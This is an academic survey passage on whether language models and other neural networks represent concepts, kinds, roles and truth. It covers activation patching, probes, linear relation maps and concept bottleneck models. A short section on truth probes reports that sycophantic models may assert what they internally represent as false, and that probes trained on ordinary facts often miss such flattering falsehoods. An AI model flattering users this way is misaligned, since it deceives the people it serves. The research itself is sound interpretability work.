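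Davies thought that networks with distributed representations couldn't have tacit knowledge. He required that all inputs with a common meaning share some physical property that sends them through the same mechanism. But "coffee" has slightly different activations in "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee", so there may be no such property. Budding replies that activations can send inputs through the same mechanism if they are merely close together, and cites an experiment, published in 2022, in which Kevin Meng and colleagues edited a language model's weights so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in another city. A model edited to place the tower in Berlin would say that one passes the Brandenburg Gate on the way there.

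Budding calls this evidence preliminary. Closeness alone is weak evidence, since two nearby activations can still lead to different results. The editing experiment is stronger evidence because it tests several consequences of one change, but it concerns a fact about a single building, not a relation between concepts.

Budding also points out that "tacit" can mean two things. A rule may have a good description but take special tools to find, or it may have no good description at all. Inspection is possible only in the first case. So the absence of written rules in a network doesn't settle whether its concept relations are readable.

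### Kinds as directions at right angles

The best-known proposal about kinds comes from Park, Choe and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*. They study the last step of a language model, which computes each token's score by multiplying the final activation by that token's unembedding vector. Gemma 2B, the model they mainly used, has about 256,000 of these vectors, each with 2,048 numbers.

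Park and colleagues treat a concept as something one could in principle vary to change the output. Two concepts are causally separable if one can vary them freely, such as whether the next word is male or female and whether it is English or French. They want a way of measuring angles, the causal inner product, under which separable concepts are at right angles. To estimate it, they transform each unembedding vector γ(y):

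```
g(y) = Cov(γ)^(−1/2) (γ(y) − mean of γ)
```

This operation, called whitening, moves the average of all the vectors to zero and stretches the space so that they vary equally in every direction. A matching change to the final activation leaves the model's probabilities unchanged.

Their prediction about kinds follows from what a vector for "animal" should do. Adding it to the final activation should make animal words more likely without favouring birds over mammals. If it favoured birds, it would be a mixture of "animal" and "bird". Every animal word must therefore have the same product with the animal vector, so "cat" is exactly as much an animal as "dog". The animal vector must also be at right angles to the difference between the "bird" and "animal" vectors.

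If the vector for "animal" is (2, 0) and the vector for "bird" is (2, 1), the difference between them is (0, 1). The dot product of the animal vector and this difference is 2×0 + 0×1 = 0, as predicted. "Bird" is then the animal vector plus something that distinguishes birds from other animals, which looks much like a KL-ONE Concept that lists only how it differs from its parent. If "bird" were (3, 1), the difference would be (1, 1) and the dot product 2, so strengthening "animal" would favour birds over other animals.

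To test this, Park and colleagues used WordNet, a database that arranges English words in a hierarchy of meanings. They took 593 noun concepts and 364 verb concepts, each with at least 50 words in Gemma's vocabulary, and estimated each concept's vector from some of its words. They scaled the products so that a word under the concept should score about 1 and any other word about 0. Words left out of the estimate scored near 1 for most noun concepts, and random words scored near 0. When they shuffled the unembedding vectors among the words, the pattern disappeared. Park and colleagues also report that subtracting the parent's vector from the child's gives the predicted right angles across the WordNet hierarchy. Results for Llama 3 8B were much the same.

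### How much of the pattern comes from the method?

Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues argue in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* (2025) that we can learn almost nothing about language models from the right angles. They ran Park and colleagues' code on made-up categories of unrelated objects and found right angles there too. They also found them for animal categories in a model whose unembedding vectors were random and untrained. "Joy" and "sadness" were also nearly at right angles, although one would expect opposites to point in opposite directions.

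Part of the explanation is that random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly always close to perpendicular. With 2,048 dimensions, the cosine of the angle between two of them is typically within about 0.02 of zero. Whitening pushes the vectors further apart. This undermines any argument that infers a meaningful relation from a right angle alone. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026), for instance, takes a causal inner product near zero as a sign that two concepts are roughly separable, but many pairs would pass that test by default.

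A small example shows how a meaningless kind can pass. Suppose whitening has made the vectors for "lemon", "Tuesday" and "fax" perpendicular, so that they are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). We declare that the three form a kind and take their average, (⅓, ⅓, ⅓), as its vector. The difference between "lemon" and this vector is (⅔, −⅓, −⅓), and its product with the vector is 2/9 − 1/9 − 1/9 = 0. So "lemon" relates to our nonsense kind exactly as "bird" should relate to "animal". (*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* has a similar example that uses the sum of the words, for which this check fails. It works with the average, which is what Park and colleagues' scaling requires.)

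But the same example suggests that the criticism doesn't apply to all of Park and colleagues' evidence. If we estimate the nonsense kind from "lemon" and "Tuesday" alone, we get (½, ½, 0). Its product with "fax", the word we left out, is 0 instead of 1. In Gemma, words left out of the estimate did score near 1, but not after Park and colleagues shuffled the vectors. Unlike the right angles, that result depends on the words under a concept having something in common.

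What related concepts have in common in a model may just reflect which words appear together. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, observe that words closer together in WordNet appear near each other more often. They fitted a curve to this tendency for a small hierarchy of organisms. The curve gives scores of about 0.57 for a kind and its parent, such as bird and animal, 0.17 for bird and fish, and 0.01 for bird and flower.

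From such a curve alone, they derived the expected geometry. The main directions of variation should separate broad kinds before narrower ones, such as plants from animals before birds from fish or flowers from trees. They found this order in Gemma 2B and in word2vec, a much simpler method that learns word vectors from co-occurrence. Across many hierarchies sampled from WordNet, the agreement was well above what they got after shuffling the labels. Vectors constructed from the fitted curve also reproduced Park and colleagues' near-right angles between a parent concept and what its child adds.

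As a control, Nava and Wyart paired children with the wrong parents, and the right angles disappeared. A wrong parent fails because its words don't include the child's, so this control can't rule out a nonsense parent whose words do include them. Ours passed with "lemon".

On this account the geometry is real, but no special mechanism for kinds is needed to explain it. A network could still use the geometry, since a useful structure can have an accidental origin. But one can infer less from it, because "bird" occurs near "animal" exactly as often as "animal" occurs near "bird", although birds are a kind of animal and not the reverse, and many words occur together for other reasons.

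### Roles as linear maps

A KL-ONE Role connects a company to its officers, or an activity to its place. The closest thing in a language model may be a fixed calculation that turns the activation for one thing into the activation for another. Hernandez, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, looked for such calculations in the form

```
o ≈ W s + b
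```

Here s is the activation for the subject, such as Miles Davis, and o is the activation from which the model produces the answer, such as "trumpet". W and b are specific to the relation, here playing an instrument, and are the same for every musician. The researchers obtain W in much the same way as the matrix of the Jacobian lens.

This approximation consistently beat guessing and predicted the model's answers for most relations, but it failed badly for some. GPT-J, an early open model, could name the chief executives of 69 companies in the test, but no linear method matched more than 6% of its answers on that relation. That relation is close to Brachman's own example, the officers of a company. GPT-J evidently connects a company to its chief executive in some other way, perhaps by a more complicated calculation or by looking up each case separately. *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability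 Without the Relation* (2026) examines which relations are linear.

Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, extended the method to hierarchies. They learned a separate map for each subject area and each level, for example from cities to countries and from countries to regions. They ran a map backwards from a parent to get a direction that its children should share. They then tested the maps on branches kept out of training, so maps trained on places in Europe, the Americas and Oceania were tested on places in Asia and Africa.

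The table compares the method with a support vector machine, a kind of linear classifier, on Llama 3.1 8B, with results averaged over levels. Accuracy is the share of cases in which a method picked the right parent. To test causality, the researchers subtracted one parent's direction from the child's activation and added another's. For example, they subtracted France's direction from the activation for Paris and added Germany's. The causality score is the share of cases in which the model then rated the new parent more likely than the old one.

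| Subject area | Accuracy, classifier | Accuracy, linear maps | Causality, classifier | Causality, linear maps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locations | 0.55 | 0.68 | 0.58 | 0.67 |
| Research topics | 0.36 | 0.52 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| Persons | 0.63 | 0.89 | 0.32 | 0.65 |
| Organizations | 0.72 | 0.93 | 0.35 | 0.57 |
| Organisms | 0.55 | 0.72 | 0.28 | 0.57 |

The classifier even had an advantage, since it had seen some of the test data. These are good results for such a simple method, and the causality scores show that the directions influence the model's output. But the scores don't show that all the model's other inferences about the child change with its parent, as tacit knowledge of the hierarchy would require.

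Sakata and colleagues found that each subject area has its own subspace of about 150 to 250 dimensions, but that the hierarchies inside these subspaces have very similar shapes. KL-ONE reflects Brachman's idea of a level that is neutral about subject matter, using one kind of link for dogs, companies and triangles. The language models instead seem to have something like a separate copy of the same arrangement for each subject.

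Woods would also have objected to the notation in this work, which uses one symbol for three different relations. "Cairo ⊂ Egypt" means that Cairo is a part of Egypt, "Lionel Messi ⊂ soccer player" that Messi is an instance of a soccer player, and "Cetacea ⊂ mammal" that whales and dolphins are a kind of mammal. Accurate maps for all three don't show that the model distinguishes these relations.

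### Which colour belongs to which shape

The maps concern lasting knowledge about cities or musicians. A model also has to keep track of new information in its current input. If a text mentions a green square and a blue circle, the concepts "green", "blue", "square" and "circle" are all active, and the model also has to record which colour goes with which shape.

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, report that language models link entities to their attributes using binding ID vectors. The model adds one such vector to the activations for "green" and "square" and a different one to those for "blue" and "circle". It can then find the square's colour by looking for the colour with a matching vector. Interventions on the activations supported this account in every sufficiently large model of the Pythia and LLaMA families. The vectors form a continuous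 range, and the closer two of them are, the harder they are for the model to distinguish.

Unlike tensor products, this method relies on the language model keeping a separate activation for each token. If we added the four tagged activations together, the total would be the same whichever colour went with which shape. Tensor products preserve the pairing even in a single sum, because they multiply each filler by its role. So the models solve Fodor and Pylyshyn's problem partly by storing the pieces in separate places, which is closer to written symbols than one might have expected.

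*Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) reports that models find a matching item in a list through its position, through the word it is paired with (a lexical mechanism), and through a pointer directly to the item itself (a reflexive mechanism). The prevailing view had been that they use position. In tests on nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters and ten tasks, the positional mechanism worked well for items near the beginning or end of a text but became unreliable in the middle. Someone inspecting a model only for positions would therefore misread how it handles items in the middle of a long list.

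A shared tag shows that "green" and "square" belong together but not how, rather like one of Woods's links without its label. The information that green is the square's colour has to come from elsewhere, presumably from what the model has learned about colours and shapes. A binding also records a claim from one text about one square, so in KL-ONE's terms it is closer to an assertion than to part of the concept of a square.

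### Is subsumption computed or only observed?

Park and colleagues' geometry offers a rule for deciding whether one concept falls under another. If "animal" is (2, 0) and "bird" is (2, 1), their dot product is 4, the same as the dot product of "animal" with itself. So "bird" has the full amount of "animal" and falls under it. The dot product of "bird" with itself is 5, so "animal" doesn't have the full amount of "bird" and doesn't fall under it. An observer could run this check on any two concept vectors without consulting WordNet.

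But Park and colleagues used WordNet to make the vectors. They define one concept as subordinate to another if every word for the first is also a word for the second, and they estimate each concept's vector from its list of words. This treats concepts as sets, a view Brachman rejected, except that the sets contain words instead of things. "Creature with a heart" and "creature with a kidney" would have the same list of animal words and therefore the same vector, and each would be subordinate to the other, whereas KL-ONE's classifier would keep them separate.

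The maps partly avoid this circularity because they work on branches held out of training. However, the parents they return sometimes contradict each other. For "dolphin", the method correctly gave Cetacea at one level but fish at the next. It placed the Chinese city of Leping in both India and Eastern Asia. In KL-ONE, a Concept that belongs under Cetacea also belongs under everything above Cetacea, so this kind of mistake can't arise unless someone has defined Cetacea wrongly. Absorption would complicate reading the hierarchy from sparse autoencoder latents, since a latent for "animal" may be inactive on dogs.

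Sakata and colleagues also kept only the examples that the model had already answered correctly in a multiple-choice test. Their maps thus recover links that the model demonstrably has, just as a program for an older semantic network followed links that someone had drawn. On this evidence, an observer can detect many subsumption relations in a language model but can't yet derive them from the concepts' content.

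A closer equivalent of the classifier would start with a description that is not yet in the hierarchy. Researchers could tell a model that a "dorv" is a bird that nests in chimneys, and check whether the activation for "dorv" acquires the animal component although the text never mentions animals. They could then remove the link between birds and animals and check whether the model stops classifying dorvs, sparrows and owls as animals. A correct answer to "Is a dorv an animal?" would show only conformity, since the model might have inferred it from the mention of nesting.

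## Do models keep a concept apart from its word, its referents and its truth?

A model that learned what a dorv is would have a concept without instances. To pass the test of independence from denotation, it must also distinguish concepts that have the same instances and be able to hold a concept without making a claim. Language models raise a further difficulty because they learn mostly from text, so what looks like a concept of dogs may be just a detailed record of how people use the word "dog".

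### Changing the concept but not the language

Translation lets researchers separate a concept from its word. "Book" and the Italian "libro" are different words with the same meaning. If a model uses a single concept for both, researchers should be able to replace that concept in the activations without changing the language.

Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *Separating Tongue from Thought*, tried this with Llama 2 7B, an open language model with 32 layers. They used pairs of prompts, each with five examples of translated words followed by a new word to translate. One prompt might ask for "book" from German to Italian, and the other for "lemon" from French to Chinese. They took the activation at the last token of the first prompt, copied it to the same place in the second prompt at a single layer, and let the model continue. This kind of intervention is known as activation patching.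 Over 200 pairs of prompts, the usual result depended on the layer:

| Layer of the copied activation | What the model writes |
|---|---|
| 0–11 | "Lemon" in Chinese |
| 12–16 | "Lemon" in Italian |
| 17–31 | "Book" in Italian |

Copying an early activation from the first prompt into the second doesn't change the output. From about layer 12, the activation carries the output language but not yet the concept, so the model translates the second prompt's word into the first prompt's language. Later activations carry both the language and the concept.

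Although the language and the concept arrive at different layers, they could still be entangled. The model might have one concept of a book for German and another for French, with a separate procedure for each pair of languages. Dumas and his co-authors tested this by averaging activations across languages. Suppose an activation is the sum of a part for the concept and a part for the language. In an invented example, "book" might be (4, 1) in German and (4, −1) in Spanish. The average is (4, 0), which keeps the full 4 for "book". If the two languages had unrelated representations, such as (4, 1) and (−2, 3), the average would be (1, 2), which needn't mean anything.

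They averaged the activations for "book" from five language pairs and inserted the result at the word "lemon" in the French-to-Chinese prompt. Llama 2 wrote "book" in Chinese, with a higher probability than when the activation came from one language pair. Averaging over different prompts in the same two languages didn't produce this gain, so averaging alone doesn't explain it. The researchers found the same gain in several other models. Llama 2 could also write a definition from the averaged activation, about as good as the one it wrote from the word itself.

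*When Meanings Meet* (Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to 256 pairs of concepts and 26 saved versions of EuroLLM 1.7B, a small European model, from different stages of its training. For most language pairs, the averaged activations worked at least as well as ordinary translation, even early in training. But some of the apparent gain came from the model sometimes translating a word it would otherwise have copied, or choosing another sense of an ambiguous word, rather than from better translation. For example, EuroLLM tends to copy the French "coin", which means a corner, into English as "coin". "Femme" can mean a woman or a wife, and the dataset accepts only one of them.

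This is a flaw if the experiment is meant to measure translation skill, but it is arguably useful for our question. Words in other languages mostly don't share the ambiguity of "femme", so averaging over them should leave one sense of the word, which is closer to a concept than the word is.

The experiments used simple nouns and, as Dumas and his co-authors note, left out concepts peculiar to one language, such as the German "Waldeinsamkeit", the feeling of being alone in the woods. A shared concept might also just be an English one. Qian and Scherrer (2026), in *Language Defaults Before Content*, investigated this in Gemma 3 4B, a 34-layer model. They chose passages that the model translated well in one direction and badly in another, and copied the last activation from the successful run into the failing one. As controls, they copied an activation from a different passage, or the average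 over all passages.

When the successful run translated into English, copying at layers 15–16 switched the output to English, and an activation from an unrelated passage did this just as well as the matching one. The matching activation did better than the controls only from layer 17 onward. The pattern was clearer in a multiple-choice reading task, on questions that the model got right in one language and wrong in another. Copying the activation for the same question gave 22% accuracy at layer 16 and 71% at layer 17, while copying one for a different question gave about 25%, the rate expected from guessing. The model settled on a particular language other than English only around layer 24.

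So Gemma's activations lean towards English before they carry any content. The lean was the same for every passage, and the researchers could produce it by adding one fixed direction, so it doesn't make the content English. But it does mean that only part of the activation is language-independent.

### Heads that copy meanings

Other researchers have found separate model components for words and meanings. An attention head is a component that copies information from an earlier position in the text to the current one. Some heads copy one token at a time. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) searched four models for heads that copy a whole word.

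Their method relies on words that the model splits into several tokens, such as "waxwing" ("w", "ax", "wing"). They gave the model a sequence of random tokens followed by "waxwing", then the same random tokens followed by only "w". They took each head's output at the last random token before this final "w" and copied it into a version of the prompt with different tokens in the first half, so that nothing there pointed to "waxwing". A head that copies single tokens would make only "w" more likely, so a head that makes "ax" more likely, two tokens ahead, is probably copying the whole word. The heads that scored highest on this test were mostly not the ones that copied single tokens, and they tended to attend to the last token of a word, where earlier studies had located its meaning.

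Feucht and her co-authors then replaced the output of each group of heads with an average, so that it no longer depended on the text, and gave the models lists of ten words to copy or convert. In Llama 2 7B, the results were roughly as follows:

| Task | Without the concept heads | Without the token heads |
|---|---|---|
| Translate words, or give synonyms or antonyms | Much worse | Little change |
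| Copy English words | Little change | Little change |
| Copy nonsense | Little change | Fails |

The separation was less clear in Pythia, the model with the least training. When Llama 2 had to copy a whole sentence without its 32 strongest token heads, it produced a paraphrase. Llama 3, asked to copy a short Python loop, wrote the same calculation more compactly. The researchers compare this with a patient who, after a brain injury, read the word "canary" aloud as "parrot".

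They also repeated the translation experiment with the heads alone. Copying the outputs of about 80 concept heads from a Spanish-to-Italian prompt for "child" into a Japanese-to-Chinese prompt made Llama 2 write the Chinese word for "child". Copying from a different group of heads, which earlier work had linked to the task the model is performing, changed the output language but not the concept. Together, the results are better evidence that the concept and the output language are separate than either result alone, because each can be changed without changing the other.

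The concept heads also help with reading the activations. *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces* (Feucht, Wallace and Bau, 2025) tested sums such as Athens − Greece + China, which should give Beijing. The nearest word was correct 47% of the time with Llama 2's raw activations, and 80% of the time with activations first passed through the concept heads' weights. The raw activations evidently mix a word's meaning with other information, such as its spelling, and the concept heads select mainly the meaning.

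None of these experiments can separate a concept from its referents. "Child" and its Chinese translation apply to the same people, so an activation that encoded only the set of children would also be the same in both languages. To make that separation, researchers need two descriptions that pick out the same thing in different ways.

### Two descriptions of one person

*Language Models Can Resolve Reference Compositionally, But It's Not Their Native Strength* (Evelo, Fowlie and Paperno, 2026) uses small invented worlds for this. Its Personal Relation Task lists who is whose friend, enemy, parent or child among six people. In a simplified version with four people, Amber's friend is Christina, whose enemy is Bryan. Amber's enemy is Dana, whose friend is Bryan. "Amber's friend's enemy" and "Amber's enemy's friend" therefore both refer to Bryan, the first through Christina and the second through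 Dana.

In the extensional task, one has to name the person. In the intensional task, one has to write the description as a formula, which would be enemy(friend(amber)) for the first phrase and friend(enemy(amber)) for the second. There was also a version with arbitrary letters for the people and relations, where a correct formula looks like x(k(h)). Five models took the tests: GPT-4.1, o3-mini, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen2.5 32B and a DeepSeek version of that Qwen model with training in step-by-step reasoning. The researchers also tested 32 people, but only on phrases with two relations. These are average percentages of correct answers, calculated from the published scores:

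| Task | People, two relations | Models, two relations | Models, five relations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula, in English words | 89 | 98 | 96 |
| Formula, in letters | 53 | 94 | 92 |
| Person, in English words | 84 | 97 | 87 |
| Person, in letters | 81 | 84 | 56 |

Across all conditions, the models scored 95% on formulas and 80% on finding the person, while the human participants scored 71% and 83%. Evelo and her co-authors conclude that humans and language models have opposite strengths, and suggest that the models' weakness comes from learning language without contact with the things it refers to.

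The letters account for much of this contrast. With English words and short phrases, the models did about equally well on both tasks, and the people did slightly better on formulas than on finding the person. The English formulas are also weak evidence that a model has grasped a sense, because one can write them by rearranging the question's words without looking at the list of relations.

Much of the difficulty in finding the person may lie in keeping track of the steps involved, rather than in a lack of contact with the world. With letters, a model has to convert the names and follow the relations, and it can make a mistake at any step. On the longest phrases in letters, Qwen found the right person 25% of the time, not far above the 17% expected from guessing among six people. The version with reasoning training found the right person 78% of the time, although it had no more contact with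 people than Qwen did. This comparison covers only one pair of models.

The researchers scored the two tasks separately, so we can't tell whether writing the formula first would help a model find the person. They tested only the models' answers and left the internal workings to future research. A model could give two correct formulas and one correct name without keeping two descriptions of Bryan in its activations.

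Settling this requires testing how the later layers use the activations for the two phrases. A difference between the activations isn't enough, because almost any change of wording or context produces one, as in Schüle's example of "play". Researchers could copy the activation for "Amber's friend's enemy" from the world above into the same question about another world, in which Christina's enemy is Dana. If the model answers "Dana", the activation carried a description, which the model then applied to the new list. If it answers "Bryan", the model had already replaced the description with the person.

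In the Jacobian lens experiment with the animal that spins webs, "spider" appeared in the readout before the model gave the number of legs, which suggests that models do make such replacements. The experiment doesn't show whether the description was still available, which the model would need to handle cases like George and the morning star.

### What do truth directions track?

"Amber's friend is Bryan" can be true or false, unlike a description such as "Amber's friend". Woods required that a network be able to represent a proposition without implying that it is true. A language model needs this ability whenever it reads fiction, a question or a claim it is about to reject.

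Researchers have looked for the difference by training linear probes on true and false statements, and they call the direction of a successful probe a truth direction. These probes often score almost perfectly on statements like those they were trained on but can fail on other kinds. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), probes trained on simple positive statements were nearly perfect from layer 4. On the negated versions of those statements, the probes from layers 4–10 had an AUC of about 0, meaning they ranked almost every false statement above the true ones.

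A probe that ignores the word "not" could judge plain statements correctly and their negations incorrectly. For example, a probe that responds to whether the two places in a statement belong together would correctly accept "Paris is in France" and reject "Paris is in Japan", but it would also wrongly accept "Paris is not in France" and reject "Paris is not in Japan". In the middle layers, the same type of probe handled negation well, so by then the model had apparently combined "not" with the rest of the sentence.

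If the early layers represent "Paris is in France" inside a sentence that denies it, they hold a proposition without asserting it, as Woods wanted. But the probe may have detected only that "Paris" and "France" often occur together, which isn't a proposition. Pairs of statements with the same words in different roles, such as "France is larger than Belgium" and "Belgium is larger than France", could show which it is.

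Probes can also fail on types of truth or lying they weren't trained on. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) compares probes for Llama 3.3 70B across several types. Probes trained on any of five types of truth worked well on the other four, but probes trained on sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) did not carry over to those five. For another type of lying, the AUC was about 0.28, well below the 0.5 expected from guessing. A probe trained on all the types at once did well on all of them, so some direction separates true from false across these cases, although training on one type may not find it.

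Sycophancy matters because a sycophantic model may assert something that it represents as false. The paper also found that probes carried over between sycophancy and the five types of truth much better in base models, which have learned only to predict text, than in versions trained as chat assistants. Chat training seems to move sycophancy to a separate direction. A probe's success on ordinary facts is therefore a poor guide to whether it will recognise a flattering falsehood, particularly in the chat assistants that people use.

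These probes also share a problem with Allen's chess experiment. Researchers label the statements by whether they are true, and a good model accepts nearly all the true ones, so the labels can't separate "true" from "accepted by the model". The two differ when the model is mistaken. If it firmly accepts that Sydney is the capital of Australia, a probe for what the model accepts should return a positive result for that statement, and a probe for truth should return a negative one.

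An intervention would provide stronger evidence. If a direction marks a claim as accepted, strengthening it for "the Eiffel Tower is in Berlin" should lead the model to use that claim later, for instance when explaining how to get to the tower. If the prompt is instead "Suppose the Eiffel Tower were in Berlin", the model should be able to work out the consequences but still answer "Paris" when later asked where the tower is. Correct answers to such questions would show that the model treats accepted and supposed claims differently, and patching could then show which part of the activation causes the difference.

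### Do a model's concepts refer to anything?

According to some philosophers, a model might pass all these tests and still contain nothing that refers to a dog or to Paris. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue from the premises that words need certain intentions behind them to mean anything and that language models can't have such intentions.

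They support the first premise with a story about Sita, who sees something stuck in a window, takes it for the flying animal and says "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat. Most people would judge that she said something false, although the sentence is true if "bat" means a cricket bat. So her intention must help to determine what "bat" meant. They extend this to all words, because any string of letters could in principle mean anything, and somebody must intend to use it according to the conventions of a particular language.

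The intentions they require are modest. It is enough that a speaker's concepts correspond to the expressions she understands, and that her thought explains what she says. She needn't think about conventions or be able to state them. So the second premise is partly a claim about how language models work, which experiments can check.

Some of Hattiangadi and Schoubye's arguments for that premise are doubtful. They say that splitting text into tokens destroys the information about which units have meaning, but Feucht and her co-authors found heads that pick out whole words from their pieces. They also say that a model encodes "bat" as the same vector whether it refers to an animal or a piece of sports equipment. This is true of the vector that enters the first layer, but later layers use the context, as they do with "play". And when researchers replace "spider" with "ant" in the activations,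 the number of legs in the output changes to match, so an internal state does seem to explain the output.

These corrections do not resolve their deeper objection. Even if an activation distinguishes the two kinds of bat and controls what the model writes, one may still ask why it represents bats rather than just a pattern in text.

One reply is that a speaker who picks up a word also picks up its reference. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen, whose argument Hattiangadi and Schoubye discuss, imagine Lucy, who reads on an unreliable website that Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. She knows nothing else about Peano, and the claim is false, because the proof was Gödel's. Yet when she repeats the claim, she says something false about Peano, because she picked up the name from a community that uses it for him. Language models learn from the writing of such a community, so perhaps their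 words refer in the same way.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer with a point from the philosopher Saul Kripke. Someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark isn't using it to refer to the emperor. To borrow a name's reference, a speaker must intend to use the name as others do. Mandelkern and Linzen accept that some such intention may be necessary, but think it would have to be so slight that nobody has shown that models lack it. Experiments could test whether a model keeps separate track of an emperor and an aardvark with the same name, but not whether this counts as an intention, which depends on what the word "intention" should cover.

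### A map of the world or a map of the text?

Another reply relies on structure instead of borrowed names. A map represents a city because the distances between points on the map match the distances between places. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, asks whether activations could represent the world in a similar way.

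He starts from a thought experiment by Emily Bender and Alexander Koller. Two people on separate islands exchange messages through an underwater cable. A clever octopus taps the cable, learns the statistical patterns in the messages and eventually replies in place of one of them. The octopus has never come across a coconut, so it seems unable to mean coconuts by "coconut", however sensible its answers are.

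The octopus may nevertheless have learned something with the same structure as life on the islands. Williams cites Mostafa Abdou and colleagues, who found in 2021 that the more alike two colours are, the more alike the activations for their names tend to be in BERT and two similar models. The match was modest but statistically significant. Other researchers found directions in Llama 2's activations that correspond to the order of historical events and to geographical location.

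Williams warns that this isn't enough, because such matches are easy to find. Any set of things matches any other set of the same size under some pairing and some choice of relations. Philosophers who favour this account therefore also require that the system use the match and succeed at its task because of it. For example, a rat's brain contains place cells, each active when the rat is in a particular location. In some models of navigation, the rat plans a route by running through the connections between these cells. The plan works to the extent that those connections match the layout of the rat's surroundings.

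Researchers could test this condition in a language model much as they test for use, by moving the model's representation of Madrid along the direction for longitude and checking whether its answers about distances, time zones and neighbouring countries shift to match. If only the probe's output changes, the model isn't using its map.

Even a map that the model uses might reflect only patterns in the text. People tend to mention neighbouring cities together, so a map based on word patterns could also match geography. Nava and Wyart suggested a similar explanation for the hierarchy of kinds. To test this, researchers would need places that are close together but rarely appear in the same text, and others that are far apart but often do. A model that placed them correctly would have learned more than which names occur together. Williams takes seriously the possibility that models trained only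 on text represent the world in this way, but he doesn't claim that anyone has established it.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye make an argument that no such experiment can refute. They imagine a community whose language, English*, has the same grammar as English but very different meanings. If its texts had exactly the same statistical patterns as ours, a model trained on them would have the same weights and outputs as one trained on English. Examining every activation would not reveal which community the text came from.

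It isn't obvious that such a community is possible. The patterns in our sentences about Madrid depend partly on where Madrid is, so speakers of English* would have to talk about something else with the same structure. If they could, Mandelkern and Linzen might reply that the two models refer to different things because they learned from different communities, just as the reference of Lucy's "Peano" depends on people she has never met.

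KL-ONE is in much the same position, since only the engineer's intention ties its definition of a triangle to triangles, and the system doesn't store that intention. It still keeps the definition separate from "polygon with exactly three angles". Researchers can therefore test whether a network makes such distinctions without first settling whether its concepts refer to anything.

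## Can an explicit concept layer be built into a network?

KL-ONE users decided on their concepts before the system did any reasoning. Engineers can do something similar with a neural network. They list the concepts, train the network to give each one a value for every input, and make it compute its answer from those values. Each concept has its own unit from the start, so nobody has to search for it afterwards.

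*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) revived this idea for modern networks. Researchers had used it in 2009 to recognise faces and animals, but ordinary networks soon became more accurate, and many people concluded that readable concepts reduce accuracy.

### Two functions with concepts in between

A concept bottleneck model consists of two functions. The first, g, turns an input x into a list of numbers, one for each concept. The second, f, turns those numbers into an answer:

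```
ĉ = g(x)
ŷ = f(ĉ)
```

For a photograph of a bird, ĉ might contain 0.97 for "black wings" and 0.02 for "hooked beak", and f must predict the species from these values alone. Koh and colleagues convert an ordinary network by resizing one layer to have one unit per concept and training each unit to match the labels for its concept. Every training example therefore needs labels for the concepts as well as for the answer.

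They compared three ways of training the two functions:

- In independent training, g learns to predict the concepts, and f learns to predict the answer from the correct concept labels. The two meet only after training, when f starts to receive g's predictions.
- In sequential training, g learns first, and f then learns from g's predictions, including its mistakes.
- In joint training, both learn at once by minimising the error in the answer plus λ times the error in the concepts. If λ is close to zero, the concept labels hardly matter and the result is an ordinary network.

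One task was to grade arthritis from 0 to 3 in about 36,000 knee X-rays, using ten concepts that radiologists use for the same purpose, such as bone spurs and a narrow joint space. The other was to recognise 200 species in about 12,000 photographs of birds, using 112 yes-or-no attributes such as wing colour. In the table, the knee figures are root-mean-square errors and the bird figures are the share of wrong predictions. The ordinary network's concept errors come from linear probes.

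| Training | Knee grade | Bird species | Knee concepts | Bird attributes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% | 0.529 | 3.4% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% | 0.527 | 3.4% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% | 0.543 | 3.1% |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5% | 0.680 | 9.3% |

On the knee task, the concept layer did not reduce accuracy, and the sequential model needed only about a quarter of the data to match the ordinary network. On the bird task, the layer reduced accuracy, but joint training removed most of the drop. Reading the concepts from their own units was also more accurate than probing for them in a network not trained to predict them.

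The network with the lowest error on the birds, 16.2%, predicted the attributes alongside the species rather than before it. But changing those attributes has no effect on the species it predicts.

A concept layer can also make a network less dependent on accidental clues, such as the collars in the dog pictures. Koh and colleagues cut birds out of their photographs and gave each species its own kind of background during training, then swapped the backgrounds for the test. The ordinary network got the species wrong 62.7% of the time, and the bottleneck models between 48% and 50%. Because several species share each attribute, each attribute appeared against several backgrounds in training, which made the background a less reliable clue to the attribute. Koh and colleagues don't expect every list of concepts to have this effect.

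### Correcting a concept by hand

A radiologist who sees that the model has mistaken an image flaw for a bone spur can change that value and let f recompute the grade. Koh and colleagues simulated this by replacing predicted values with the correct ones from the dataset. Correcting two of the ten knee concepts reduced the error from over 0.4 to about 0.3. The bird models also improved substantially, though only after several corrections.

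With all ten knee concepts corrected, the independent model did best, presumably because its f had learned from correct values. Corrections helped less when f was a single linear layer, and Koh and colleagues couldn't explain why. This is a drawback because a linear f is the easiest kind to read. In one joint model, trained with λ at only 0.01, correcting the knee concepts slightly increased the error.

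The bird results are somewhat optimistic. Koh and colleagues labelled the attributes by species, so if most crows in the data had black wings, every crow counted as black-winged. Their simulated expert also never made a mistake. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (2026) examines the separate question of whether real people make better decisions with these models.

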